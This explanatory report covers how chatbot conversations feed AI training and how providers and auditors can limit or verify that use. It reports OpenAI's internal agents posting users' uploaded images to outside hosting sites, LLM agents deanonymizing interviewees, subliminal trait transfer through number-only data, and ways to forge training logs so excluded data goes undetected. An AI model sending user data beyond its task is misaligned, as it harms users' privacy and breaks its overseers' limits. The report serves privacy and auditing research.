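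A filter can also remove too much and still miss personal details. *Utility-Preserving De-Identification for Math Tutoring* (2026) audited a company's redaction of its tutoring chats and found 201 messages with personal details, mostly names, that the company's system had missed. In 65% of the 4,648 messages the system had redacted, it had redacted text that wasn't personal, often because it had misclassified numbers in maths problems as identifiers such as driving-licence numbers. In a medication chat, the same fault could delete the dose, which a model needs to answer safely.

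De Bourcy and colleagues say that Privacy Filter does not guarantee anonymisation, and they recommend keeping human review for sensitive areas such as medicine. For a chatbot, that would mean showing the chat to another person to check that it doesn't identify the user.

### Finding people from what is left

The GDPR doesn't apply to anonymous information. It counts information as anonymous if nobody could identify the person using means that are reasonably likely to be used. Identifying people has become much easier now that language models can search the web.

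In December 2025, Anthropic published 1,250 interviews, with identifying details redacted, in which an AI interviewed professionals about their use of AI. Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, used ordinary AI tools with web search to link six of 24 interviews with scientists to specific scientific works. This revealed the names of the works' authors and, in some cases, identified the interviewee. Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, tried to identify 33 of the scientists and judged that their agent had identified nine correctly and two wrongly, though they had no list of true identities to check against.

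Lermen and colleagues removed the direct identifiers from the data of 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked their LinkedIn profiles. An AI agent then correctly named 226 of them (67%), at a cost of one to four dollars per attempt. The researchers acknowledge that people who link a forum account to a public CV are probably easier to find than most. But at that price, a curious person could try it on a whole dataset.

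Wen and Li (2026), in *AgentDoxx*, give a better idea of the overall risk. They examined all 1,250 interviews and verified 43 matches, or 3.4%. They also built 822 synthetic interviews around real people with public web pages, so they knew whom each one described, and the strongest models identified almost half. Masking names, places and organisations helped little. In a sample of interviews that models had identified, 85.3% were still identified by at least one model after masking. Replacing identifying details with plausible false ones halved the average success rate. False details might suit an interview about work, but changing the drug in a medication question can change the correct answer.

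The evidence on chatbot conversations is more limited. *From Weak Cues to Real Identities* (2026) describes a test on 1,916 masked ChatGPT sessions, not sorted by user, from a group of no more than 12 people. An agent combined hints about location, employer, research topic and career events to name one member correctly. One success in a small, known group doesn't give a rate for ChatGPT's users in general, but it does show that the contents of chats may link them back to accounts they were separated from.

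Zaman and Garimella (2026), in *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, studied complete chat histories donated by 1,057 ChatGPT users in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan. They removed messages in which people described themselves and asked a language model to infer personal attributes from what remained. On a scale where 1 is perfect, it scored 0.86 for country, 0.76 for gender and 0.51 for age group. The paper is inconsistent about whether the researchers also masked names and places, so the model might do worse on fully de-identified logs. The model misclassified half of the women as men and placed nobody aged 45 or over in the correct age group. A provider that stored such guesses would hold new personal data about its users, some of it false.

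Without the photo, the medication chat alone would be hard to trace to anyone, because many people take blood-pressure tablets and ibuprofen. A year of the same user's chats about her job, her town and her children's school would be easier to trace to her.

### The 53 images

On 25 September 2026, OpenAI disclosed that AI agents in its internal training and testing systems had posted images that ChatGPT users had uploaded on image-hosting sites. It had found 53 cases. Mills (2026), in *OpenAI models posted user images online in latest security episode*, called this the first publicly known example of OpenAI's agents mishandling user data. The links were not publicly listed, and the hosting companies had already removed most of the images.

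The images came from users who had not opted out of training. The Brussels Times' *OpenAI admits to posting ChatGPT users' photos online* (2026) described these users as having agreed, which overstates their consent because the setting is on by default. It also noted that 53 cases might mean 53 images or 53 people with several images each.

Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI’s rogue agents leaked 53 user images and hit US agency sites* that OpenAI called its agents' posting of user images "not an appropriate use of this data". The company said that it de-identifies such data before training and could not link the images back to accounts. It declined to say whether the images showed real people or when the agents had posted them, according to *OpenAI investigates rogue AI agents after ChatGPT user images leaked*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post. Three people familiar with OpenAI's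 practices told Reuters that some personal details might survive the anonymisation.

Every step before the posting was within the rules. The users' settings allowed training, the images had gone through de-identification, and the agents were part of the systems for which OpenAI had collected the data. A gate that compared each dataset with the job's purpose would have approved the job. In contextual integrity terms, the posting changed the recipient from training software to an outside website, which no user had agreed to. A purpose label therefore needs to limit where a job may send data as well as what it may read, particularly when the job includes agents that can act on the internet. The opt-out did help here, because an image that never enters the training systems can't leak from them.

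De-identification then made the response harder. If OpenAI can't link an image to an account, it can't notify the person who uploaded it, and a user can't search for her own photo behind an unlisted link. De-identification also weakens OpenAI's reassurance that the images came from users who allowed training, which is presumably based on the dataset the images were in. If a faulty filter had let an opted-out user's photo into that dataset, nobody could discover the mistake by looking up her account.

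A provider could instead give each record a random identifier and restrict access to the table that matches identifiers to accounts, using it only for deletions, later opt-outs and notices to people affected by a leak. The data would then count as pseudonymised rather than anonymous, so data protection law would still apply, and the table would be a target for theft. This still seems the better choice for photographs, because a face or a pharmacy label can identify someone without any link to an account. Cutting the link would remove the provider's means of contacting that person without reliably hiding who they are.

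### Summaries and embeddings

A summary can be more revealing than the chat it came from. For example, the note "Takes blood-pressure tablets, asks about painkillers" leaves out the small talk and keeps the health information. If a chatbot stores that note as a memory, the note needs the combined restrictions of every chat it was drawn from, because it can reappear in a later conversation with different settings.

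An embedding is a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a text, so that software can find similar texts by comparing lists. Nobody can read a sensitive detail, such as a drug's name, from the list, so it is easy to mistake for harmless technical data. Lermen and colleagues used embeddings to find Reddit users from their comments. They had a model summarise each user's comments from two periods at least a year apart, then converted the summaries into embeddings. When software searched 10,000 later summaries for the closest matches to a user's earlier one, the right person was among the top 15 about 80% of the time.

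Each of those summaries drew on many comments, so an embedding of one short chat would reveal much less about its author. The experiment still shows that changing the format of data does not by itself anonymise it. People's interests and habits were enough to match them, even though their names were in neither the summaries nor the embeddings. A provider that deletes a chat or honours a late opt-out should also remove the embedding, which it can do only if it recorded which chat the embedding came from.

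### Safety labels and reward models

When a safety classifier gives the medication chat a score of 0.8 for possible drug misuse, the score is a new and probably false statement about the user. The provider created the score to protect the service, so its permitted use is narrow. The provider can reasonably drop the label restricting use from a monthly total of flagged chats, but must keep it on a file of chats with their scores, because a developer would use that file to train the next classifier, which means training on the chats.

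User data is harder to trace once it has trained a reward model. A reward model learns from preference data to predict which answers people would choose, and developers use its scores to train the chatbot. Suppose a user's chat and her thumbs-down were used to train a reward model. The chatbot would later be trained on entirely different questions and receive higher scores for the kind of answer she had wanted. The chatbot's training manifest would list those questions but not her chat. To keep track of her chat, the provider has to list the reward model as an input to the chatbot, along with the restrictions on everything used to train the reward model.

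OpenAI's documents are somewhat unclear about which chats can be used this way. The company's 2025 description of training with human feedback includes only users whose settings allow model improvement, and it does not mention the exception for rated conversations.

### Synthetic prompts and test sets

Developers also use models to write new training examples. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* says the company may use "information and our models" to generate synthetic prompts, and that synthetic data may support privacy. It doesn't specify whether the "information" includes users' conversations.

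The privacy benefit depends on how closely the new prompt follows an old one. A model might receive the medication chat and write: "My father has just started a tablet for high blood pressure. Can he take ibuprofen for his back?" The details are invented, but the provider has used the user's chat to make training data, and her refusal should cover that. If a developer instead reads a medical textbook and asks for 100 questions about painkillers and blood pressure, no user's chat is involved. Between these cases, a developer might request the same questions after seeing that users often ask about drug interactions. That seems acceptable if enough chats raise the topic that removing any one of them would not change the request.

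A useful check is whether the writer, human or machine, could see the chat while writing. Software can record that automatically, whereas judging how similar two prompts are requires someone to choose a threshold, and that person will often be the one who wants the data.

Evaluation sets usually contain the original chats, so developers have little excuse for dropping the labels that restrict their use. Labels are more likely to be lost from the test's outputs. A new model's answer may repeat the drug and dose a user mentioned, and a grader's note may explain what was wrong with the advice. If developers save the best answers as training examples, they also save parts of the user's chat. The answers and notes should keep the chat's label, but an error rate calculated over thousands of chats doesn't need one.

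### Influence that a content filter misses

Searching synthetic data for personal content may not be enough to show that it is safe to release. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues first reported "subliminal learning", in which one language model could pass a trait to another through data that had no visible connection with the trait.

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the experiment with openly available models:

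1. They told a "teacher" model that it loved a particular animal, such as wolves, and asked it to continue sequences of random three-digit numbers.
2. They discarded any output that contained anything except three-digit numbers and separators, and kept 10,000 examples.
3. They fine-tuned a "student" model on those numbers, without the instruction about wolves.
4. They asked the student about its favourite animal in 50 different ways, 100 times each.

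Before fine-tuning, the model Qwen mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers. In the most extreme case, the student mentioned them in 97.9%. The preference got through a filter that allowed only numbers, which is about as strict as a content filter can be.

The effect was also fragile. That student had trained with a standing instruction that called it ChatGPT. When the researchers tested it with Qwen's usual instruction instead, it mentioned wolves less than 1% of the time. Preferences for some animals never transferred, and no preference they tried transferred with another model, Llama 3.1. The effect appeared only with LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that uses less compute because it trains a small add-on to the weights, and it disappeared when they adjusted all of the weights. Cloud and colleagues had found the effect in OpenAI's models through the company's fine-tuning service, but OpenAI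 doesn't disclose how that service trains models.

The experiments undermine the argument that data is unconnected to its source if a filter finds no trace of the source in it. They don't suggest that a user's prescription could be passed on through a list of numbers. They transferred a broad preference that researchers had planted on purpose, and a fact from one conversation among millions is a far weaker signal. Still, the provider should record which model generated each synthetic dataset and what that model had trained on. Testing the student model afterwards is a poor substitute, since the same student appeared to have a strong preference or none depending on one line of instructions.

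Another follow-up, by Schrodi and colleagues, suggests that better filters are possible. According to Nief and colleagues, Schrodi's team stopped the transfer by excluding from training the numbers that the teacher and student would have predicted differently. This filter requires access to both models, which an outside auditor would not normally have.

### Weights

A model trained on users' chats may still be able to reproduce them, even though its weights are numbers and not stored text. OpenAI tells users that its models "do not store or retain copies of the data they are trained on", which is accurate as a description of the file format. But OpenAI's 2025 description of its safeguards includes removing duplicates and training models not to repeat their training data. These safeguards would be unnecessary if models couldn't repeat that data.

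Fine-tuning on chats deserves particular attention because each conversation makes up a larger share of the training data than it would in pretraining. *Reconstruction of Personally Identifiable Information from Proprietary Data in Supervised Fine-Tuned Models* (2026) studies whether an attacker can recover the link between a user and her sensitive details from a model fine-tuned this way. Earlier work mostly looked at pretraining data or large public collections of personal information.

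If the medication chat entered a training run by mistake, its label should pass to the resulting model. The provider then couldn't use the model as normal until it had dealt with the chat's influence, which is technically difficult. Few companies would voluntarily shelve an expensive model over one conversation, and doing so would seem disproportionate. However, the FTC has ordered some companies to delete algorithms along with the personal data behind them, treating the restriction on the data as a restriction on the model.

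## Zero retention and attested hardware

Under zero data retention, a provider doesn't store prompts and responses after it processes a request. This is the simplest control, because the provider can't train or test on a chat it no longer has, and there should be no copies to label or summaries to trace.

OpenAI doesn't offer zero retention to people with personal ChatGPT accounts, as Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) notes. It offers it to approved businesses that connect their own software to its models. Suppose a pharmacy chain runs an advice chatbot this way, and the user with the blood-pressure tablets asks her question there. OpenAI processes the question and the photo, returns an answer and keeps neither. The pharmacy can still store both for as long as its own policy allows.

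### What zero retention leaves behind

With zero retention switched on, OpenAI leaves customers' content out of its abuse-monitoring logs and ignores any instruction in a request to store the response. Some data can remain all the same:

| What can remain | Where, or for how long |
|---|---|
| Encrypted intermediate calculations from a prompt, cached to save time | On the machine that processed it, for up to 24 hours |
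| Responses generated in the background | On disk, for about 10 minutes |
| Spoken answers | One hour |
| Uploaded files, saved conversations, fine-tuning jobs and tests run with OpenAI's evaluation tool | Until the customer deletes them |
| Images flagged as possible child sexual abuse material | Kept for manual review and legal reporting |
| Account details, billing records and usage statistics | Outside the promise, which covers only content |

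The short-lived copies are hard to avoid in a fast service. Saved files are a bigger gap, because a developer at the pharmacy could use them without realising that zero retention doesn't cover them. OpenAI discards a photo of the pharmacy label if the chatbot sends it along with the question, but if the chatbot first uploads the photo as a file, OpenAI keeps it until someone deletes it.

Zero retention also restricts only what the provider keeps, not what it does with a chat while the chat is in memory. Safety classifiers already read requests at that point. A provider could, in principle, also have an unreleased model answer the same request, grade the answer and save only the grade. This would test the model on the user's chat without storing any of the chat, so a customer who objects to such testing needs a separate promise that rules it out.

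Customers can't normally confirm zero retention, because a server that secretly keeps a copy sends back the same answer as one that doesn't, and an auditor sees only the machines that the company shows her. Some indirect evidence comes from the *New York Times* copyright suit, in which a court ordered OpenAI to preserve chat logs. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that OpenAI said the order didn't affect zero-retention customers because it had never had their data. A company has strong reasons not to make such a statement falsely during a lawsuit, but this is still only the company's own account.

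### How attested hardware works

Confidential computing replaces part of that word with evidence from the processor. For the medication chat, it would work like this:

1. The processor sets aside an isolated environment and encrypts its memory with a key that stays inside the chip. The machine's administrators can start or stop the program in there, but they can't read its data.
2. Before the program runs, the hardware takes a measurement, which is a hash of the code and its settings.
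3. The program creates a pair of keys, one public and one private. The chip then signs a statement containing the measurement, the public key and a random number that the user's device has just sent, which shows that the statement is fresh. This is remote attestation. The device can trace the signature back to the chip's manufacturer.
4. The device looks up the measurement in a public log of approved programs. The provider can add entries to this log but can't quietly change or remove them, so outsiders can see every program it has approved.
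5. If everything matches, the device encrypts the chat with the public key from the statement, and only the measured program can open it. For data that is already in storage, a key service makes the same checks before it releases the decryption key.

The key service fills the role of the trust authority in a sticky policy, but it can check the program directly instead of relying on the operator's promise.

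Apple's Private Cloud Compute, announced in June 2024, handles requests that are too demanding for the models on an iPhone. The phone sends requests only to servers whose software is listed in Apple's public log. The servers discard each request after answering it. They have no remote login for engineers and can export only a fixed set of logs and metrics. An outside company relays the requests and hides the phone's internet address, which makes it hard to direct a particular person's requests to a compromised server. Apple publishes the server software for researchers to inspect, and at launch it offered up to $1 million for reports of the most serious flaws.

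Apple's design comes close to making zero retention checkable. If researchers find nothing in the published software that saves requests, and phones send requests only to servers running that software, users no longer have to rely on Apple's staff to obey a rule. They still have to trust Apple's hardware, which signs the statements identifying the software each server runs.

Google followed in November 2025 with Private AI Compute, which runs Gemini models in protected environments on Google's own AI chips for features on Pixel phones. The security firm NCC Group, which Google hired to review the system, found several faults in the attestation code but concluded that the design strongly limited the exposure of users' data unless Google, as a whole organisation, decided to expose it. The design therefore makes it hard for a hacker or a rogue employee to get the data. But a purpose limit is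 a promise by the whole organisation, and users need a way to check that Google is keeping it, which the design does not provide if Google itself decides to expose the data.

### Keys that open only for named programs

Private Cloud Compute and Private AI Compute use attestation when answering requests. Google has also applied it to learning from stored data, in a system it calls "provably private insights". Google Research described the system in October 2025, using Recorder, a transcription app on Pixel phones, as an example.

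The phone encrypts a transcript and uploads it with a policy that names the programs allowed to process it. A key service, which itself runs in an attested environment, releases the key only to those programs. One program uses a language model to sort the transcripts by topic. Another counts the transcripts in each topic and adds random noise to the totals to provide differential privacy. Google's analysts see only the noisy totals.

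A similar policy for the medication chat might look like this:

```
key for:     medication chat
release to:  topic sorter     (measurement 7c1e...)
             noisy counter    (measurement b204...)
may leave:   totals with noise added
otherwise:   refuse
```

A training job would fail here whatever its declared purpose, because its measurement isn't on the list. This removes a weakness of purpose-based databases, which had to rely on the requester's description of the job. An engineer who copied the encrypted chat into a test set couldn't read it.

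How much the policy restricts then depends on what the named programs can do. If one of them accepted any instruction and returned any text, naming it in the policy would restrict almost nothing. Google's system avoids this by releasing only noisy totals, which protect individuals even if an analyst uses the model to ask an intrusive question about each transcript.

### What an attestation proves

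A valid attestation proves that a genuine chip loaded a program with a particular measurement, and that this program holds the private key to decrypt the copy of the data that the device is about to send. It doesn't show that the program is harmless. A program that saved every chat to a training folder would still have a valid measurement, and the public log would list it if the provider had approved it. The log lets outsiders notice such a program, but only if someone obtains the code and understands it.

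Attestation also doesn't show that no other copy exists. The pharmacy's app could send one copy of the question to an attested server and another to an ordinary analytics service, and the attestation would still be valid. The problem is worse in a web browser, where the provider sends the page's code again on each visit and could change where the text goes for one user on one day.

Each software update adds work because the new version of the program has a new measurement that someone needs to examine. *Improving Safety with Privacy*, a talk about possible designs for AI services by Tetali, an engineer who leads OpenAI's work on private infrastructure, lists updates among the challenges, along with appeals and incident handling. For example, a provider wants to install an emergency fix within the hour, but outside reviewers would need much longer to check it.

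### Attacks on the hardware

The signature is also only as trustworthy as the chip. In October 2025, researchers at Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the security company Synkhronix published an attack called TEE.fail. They built a device from parts costing less than $1,000 and placed it between a server's memory module and its socket, where it recorded the encrypted data passing through.

The attack exploits a shortcut in the processors' memory encryption, which always produces the same result for the same value at the same address. An attacker who watches for long enough can match these results to known values. The researchers used this to recover the secret keys that sign Intel processors' attestations. With such a key, an attacker can make an unprotected machine pass as a protected one. The researchers also showed that the same approach could undermine attestation for Nvidia's AI chips.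 A separate team led from KU Leuven had just published Battering RAM, which used a $50 device to defeat the protections of Intel and AMD processors that use an older type of memory.

Intel and AMD replied that these products are not meant to resist attacks that require physical access to the memory hardware. The companies can still sometimes mitigate such attacks, as AMD did with a firmware fix for BadRAM, a 2024 attack in which a tampered memory module misreports its size.

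The vendors' reply is reasonable for a hospital that rents servers in a guarded data centre and worries about hackers. It is much less reassuring for a purpose limit, because the AI provider whose promise is in question may own the building and employ the technicians. Apple, which uses its own chips, partly addresses this concern by photographing server components in high resolution before sealing the machines, while an observer from outside the company monitors the process. Even so, cheating would be harder than with ordinary servers, because a provider would have to tamper with machines by hand and keep the technicians quiet, whereas one engineer can copy a million chats from an ordinary database with a single command.

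### The 2026 dispute over safety monitoring

Discarding every chat makes some kinds of misuse harder to detect. Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, gave reporters the example of someone who asks about weaknesses in a company's software in one conversation and about remote access or what security tools can detect in another. Either question could come from an honest security engineer, and a filter that checks one exchange at a time can't connect the two.

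Since 9 June 2026, Anthropic has by default kept business customers' prompts to its most capable models, and the models' responses, for 30 days under its *Data retention practices for Covered Models*. Customers with zero-retention arrangements had to turn retention on to use these models. Anthropic's reasons include detecting "best-of-N" attacks, in which someone sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden request in the hope that one will work, and espionage campaigns that show up only across many requests.

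By default, no Anthropic employee can read the retained chats. If software flags a chat, a small group of approved reviewers may open it, and a tamper-proof log records each access. Anthropic deletes chats after 30 days unless they have been flagged or the law requires it to keep them, although Anthropic's *Covered Models* describes 30 days as a minimum.

In an August risk report quoted by Axios, the company predicted that the rule would be unpopular and could hurt its business, but called retention "essential to detect and prevent sophisticated attacks that span multiple requests". Many businesses declined to use the first of these models, Claude Fable 5, according to the DeepLearning.AI article. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a well-known test of AI reasoning, also declined because it didn't want to expose its private questions.

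Anthropic also says that it didn't introduce retention to train on business data, and that it has never trained on such data without explicit permission. That may well be true, but customers who had relied on Anthropic not having their chats now had to rely on it not misusing them, which is weaker protection.

OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (19 August 2026) opposes mandatory retention, arguing that it conflicts with many organisations' security obligations and their commitments to the people they serve. It accepts, however, that some risks appear only across several interactions. Its alternative, Private Safety Processing, uses automated software to examine linked interactions and send OpenAI a narrow signal about the type of activity. The content stays in storage that the customer controls. OpenAI was also developing a version that would hold the content on its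 own servers, encrypted with the customer's keys.

OpenAI began introducing the system on 22 September, according to *What Zero Data Retention Actually Buys You*, a summary of the technical guide by the consultancy Convective. If a classifier flags the medication chat as possible drug misuse, the software encrypts the question and answer and writes them to the pharmacy's own cloud storage, where the pharmacy must leave them for 30 days. OpenAI sees an alert with a category and severity, and keeps an index entry showing where the record is. The pharmacy's staff can open the record and see an ordinary question about ibuprofen. If OpenAI has restricted their account, they can share the chat to appeal.

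The software also stores a sample of other chats in this way, so a customer with "zero retention" may hold 30 days of records that it would not otherwise have kept. Sanchit Vir Gogia of Greyhound Research, quoted in CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), points out that no system can detect behaviour over time without storing some information. He thinks the companies disagreed about who should hold the evidence. In his account, Anthropic wanted enough content to investigate a case, while OpenAI wanted the customer to keep the case records and the provider to keep the alert.

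Anthropic has since moved most of the way to OpenAI's position. Its *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a system, developed with more than 100 customers, that can store monitoring data in the customer's cloud account, encrypted with the customer's keys. Software scans a rolling window of traffic for serious misuse and stolen credentials, and sends flags to the customer. During the rollout, Anthropic lets eligible customers use Fable models with zero retention for internal business applications. It still runs its real-time safety classifiers on that traffic and may withdraw the arrangement.

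Sending flags to the customer works well if a thief has stolen the customer's password, but if the customer is the attacker, the flag warns them that they've been detected. OpenAI's version handles the second case somewhat better because OpenAI gets its own alert and can act on it, though it can't read the chats to check whether the alert was a mistake.

OpenAI can also retain content in some cases. In its documentation, it reserves the right to withdraw zero retention from particular customers for particular models, with advance written notice. It may then keep their content in the encrypted abuse-monitoring logs that staff can't normally review. It may instead keep flagged content and have people read it, if it considers this reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks.

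Customers will find it harder to check the scanning software. As the DeepLearning.AI article notes, "our employees can't see it" differs from "our systems can't see it", because the scanner has to decrypt chats to examine them. When that article appeared, neither company had published an independent audit. OpenAI has since published a technical white paper, but a document describing the design can't show which program is running.

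Customer-held keys offer some protection against reuse. According to Convective, when a customer manages its own key, OpenAI's key alone can't open the stored records, so a training job couldn't simply collect them later. The remaining gap is the scanner, which suits attestation well because it is a fixed program with a small output. If it ran in an attested environment and customers could inspect its code, they could check that only a category and a severity leave that environment. Tetali argues for this general approach, in which safety checks are backed by technical guarantees that outsiders can audit, and routine human access is no longer the default.

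### Why training rarely runs this way

Training on attested hardware could give outsiders strong evidence about what went into a model. The environment would sign a list of the datasets the training program had read, together with a hash of the finished weights. Providers have mostly used attested hardware to answer requests and gather statistics rather than to train models, partly because of speed.

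A protected AI chip calculates at nearly full speed, but encrypting the data that moves in and out takes time. The delay is small when a model answers requests. In tests of Nvidia's H100 chip by the confidential-computing company Phala, protection slowed most typical language-model queries by less than 7%, and the largest models by almost nothing. Training slows much more because it spreads the work over many chips, which must exchange their results at every step. Researchers at the University of Southern California reported in 2025 that training steps on four protected H100 chips took about eight times as long on average as on unprotected ones, and more than 40 times as long in the worst case. A frontier training run uses tens of thousands of chips and costs a great deal, so a slowdown of that size would rule out protected training at that scale.

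The figures come from hardware that couldn't efficiently encrypt the direct links between chips. Nvidia added that ability to its next generation, Blackwell, which it claims runs nearly as fast with protection on as off. That would remove much of the slowdown, although a result on one server doesn't show how large the slowdown would be across a whole data centre.

The way engineers train models may be harder to overcome. They look at samples of the data, change the code when something goes wrong and restart from saved copies of the model, often many times in one run. An environment that nobody can look into makes all of this slower, and each code change needs a new measurement and a new log entry. A developer would also have to publish its training code, which is among its most valuable secrets, or at least show it to a trusted reviewer.

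Providers also have less to gain from attested training. Apple and Google had to persuade people to send private requests to their servers, and banks wouldn't use Anthropic's best models without better terms. By the time a training run begins, the provider already has the chats and doesn't need to offer proof to get them. A regulator or a large customer could give providers a reason to attest training by demanding it. Attestation would show that a particular model was trained on a particular list of data, but the provider could still train a second model on the excluded chats using unattested hardware.

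## Checking whether excluded data reached a trained model

Without attested hardware, an outsider can look for the medication chat in the provider's training records or test the finished model for signs of it. The records can prove that the chat isn't listed, but the provider also has to show that they are complete. Testing the model doesn't depend on the records, but it misses most texts that the model saw only once.

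### Committing to a dataset

The provider first has to fix the contents of its training set, so that it can't quietly change them after a complaint. It can do this without publishing any chats by building a hash tree, also called a Merkle tree. The method, which *PrivaDE* (2025) outlines in a paper on data marketplaces, works like this:

1. The provider hashes every record in the training set.
2. It joins the hashes in pairs, hashes each pair, and repeats this until a single hash remains, called the root.
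3. It publishes the root. Changing any record would change the root, so the provider has committed itself to this exact dataset.
4. To prove that a record is in the set, it reveals the hashes that a checker needs to recompute the path from that record to the root.

For a billion records, the path needs only about 30 hashes, or roughly a kilobyte.

A user who opted out wants proof that their record is absent. An ordinary hash tree can't provide this, because a record missing from one place could be anywhere else in the tree. *Zk-SNARK for String Match* (2025) describes a tree in which a record's hash determines its position. The provider can then show that the position where the medication chat would have to be is empty, without revealing anything about other users' chats.

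The provider could still commit to a clean dataset and train on a different one, so it must also prove that the model came from the committed data. *Verifiable and Provably Secure Machine Unlearning* (Eisenhofer, Riepel et al., 2022) describes a system that provides both proofs when a user asks for deletion, tested on simple statistical models and small neural networks. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) summarises ZkAudit, a system that also proves that training on a committed dataset produced the committed weights, and then lets auditors ask further questions about both. Linking the hash tree to the model takes much more computation than the hash tree itself.

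### Re-running parts of the training

One way to make that link is to repeat some of the training. *Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) proposed a training log that would let a company prove it had trained a model that someone later stole. The log contains checkpoints (saved copies of the weights), the examples used between them and the training settings. A verifier loads one checkpoint, repeats the listed steps and compares the result with the next checkpoint. The two often differ slightly because chips may add the same numbers in a different order and round them differently, so the verifier has to allow a small difference.

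*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) adapts this to check what a model trained on. A government could not feasibly repeat entire runs, because it would need as much computing power for audits as all AI developers combined. The paper's tests instead rely on the fact that a model predicts a passage unusually well just after training on it, an effect that then fades. A verifier can test a sample of the listed data at each checkpoint and re-run only the stretches of training that look suspicious. On GPT-2, a model with 124 million parameters, the tests used about 1.3% as much computing power as training, not counting any re-running.

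These tests work best against a provider that lists data it didn't use. An opted-out user has the opposite worry, that the provider used her chat without listing it. Re-running the right stretch of training can reveal unlisted data, but Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their method would miss a modest amount of data added in a few places, and one chat is much less than that. The verifier also needs access to the training data, so checking one user's opt-out could mean showing other users' chats to an auditor. The method also doesn't cover reinforcement learning, which developers often use to train chatbots on people's preferences, because the data for it doesn't exist in advance.

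*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes a system that records every update in a signed log as it happens. Each entry contains fingerprints of the data used and of the weights before and after the update, and the system replays a random 1% of updates as a check. A verifier can then look up a particular text in the log. On a model with 2 billion parameters, the system made training at most 19% slower and used at most 11% more memory, an overhead that a provider could plausibly accept.

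The system almost always detected undeclared data when there was enough of it to poison a model. But hiding one chat might take only one false update, and replaying 1% of updates would catch that about once in a hundred attempts. If a provider falsified 300 updates, the chance of catching at least one would be about 95%. The practical version also depends on a disguised program that runs on the trainer's own machines. Liu and Sharma assume that the trainer can't copy or alter this program, which is a strong assumption about a large AI company with a reason to cheat.

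### Zero-knowledge proofs of training

A zero-knowledge proof lets a provider show, without revealing the data or the weights, that it carried out a computation correctly. The provider's software turns each training step into a set of equations and proves that the provider has numbers that satisfy all of them. Anyone can check the proof quickly, without trusting a chip manufacturer or repeating the computation.

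The difficulty is the cost of producing the proof. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, compare published systems, and Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *zkLLMPoT*, give figures for some earlier ones. The figures come from different hardware and settings, so they give only a rough comparison:

| System | What it proves | Size of model | Time to produce the proof |
|---|---|---|---|
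| Kaizen (2024) | One full training step | VGG-11, an image classifier | About 15 minutes |
| Verifiable Fine-Tuning (2025) | One LoRA fine-tuning step | Not reported | 17 to 31 seconds |
| VeriLoRA | One LoRA fine-tuning step | 3 to 13 billion parameters | 2 to 4 minutes |
| zkLLMPoT (2026) | How well a model predicts chosen text | 1.1 to 13 billion parameters | 41 to 131 seconds, for the main operations |

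LoRA is the easiest kind of fine-tuning to prove because it trains only a small add-on to the weights, but a VeriLoRA proof still takes about a thousand times as long as the training step. At that rate, proving a 10,000-step job that trains in 20 to 40 minutes would take two to four weeks on one chip. Checking the proofs is much faster. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) combines 10,000 proofs into a certificate that a laptop can verify in about an eighth of a second.

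A provider could therefore feasibly generate a proof for a short fine-tuning run, but none of these systems has produced one for a frontier model's pretraining. Some researchers are more optimistic. Liu and Sharma cite a 2026 paper by Peigné, Nguyen and Wang titled *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*.

zkLLMPoT avoids most of the cost by not proving the training at all. The provider commits to the finished weights, the auditor then chooses some text, and the provider proves how well the committed model predicts it. Because the weights are fixed first, the provider can't adjust the model to suit the auditor's text. The proof doesn't show what the model trained on, but an auditor could use it to get a trustworthy score for the medication chat without seeing the weights, and then apply the statistical tests described below.

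### Forged training logs

A log that survives re-running can still be false. In each training step, software computes a gradient for every example in a batch, which is the direction in which changing the weights would increase the model's error on that example fastest. It then averages the gradients and moves the weights a small step the opposite way:

```
new weights = old weights - learning rate × average gradient of the batch
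```

Only a batch's average gradient affects the weights, so two different batches can produce almost the same update. *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (Thudi, Jia and colleagues, 2021) shows how a provider could use this to falsify a training log. Suppose one batch contained the medication chat. The provider draws many batches that don't contain it, computes the update each would have produced, and logs the batch whose update is closest to the real one. It repeats this for every step that used the chat, so the log describes a training run without the chat even though the model hasn't changed.

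Larger batches are easier to forge, because the average gradients of random batches vary less as the batches grow. If single examples' gradients have total variance σ², the average of *b* examples has variance σ²/*b*. In an experiment with a small classifier of handwritten digits, Thudi and colleagues forged batches of 1,000 images with an error of about one millionth, measured as the distance between the two sets of weights. They concluded that a log of checkpoints and batches can't prove that a record was absent, and that an auditor has to verify the training procedure itself. *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (2023) considers how an accused model owner could use such a log as a defence.

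Researchers disagree about how serious this is. Baluta and colleagues replied that computer arithmetic is deterministic, so a verifier with the original hardware, software and random seeds should accept no error, and the known forgeries would fail. Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice*, considered zero tolerance for error unrealistic when the original hardware isn't available. They found that when a forger replaced the whole batch, the error was usually at least 10,000 times larger than in an honest re-run, so a careful verifier would notice.

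The results were less reassuring when only one example was replaced, which is all that hiding one chat requires. With batches of 100 and the low-precision number format bfloat16, which is common in training large models, a forged training step sometimes had no more error than an honest one. At other points in training its error was far larger, and a forger has to succeed at every step that used the hidden chat. The models had fewer than 6 million parameters, so the errors may differ in a large language model.

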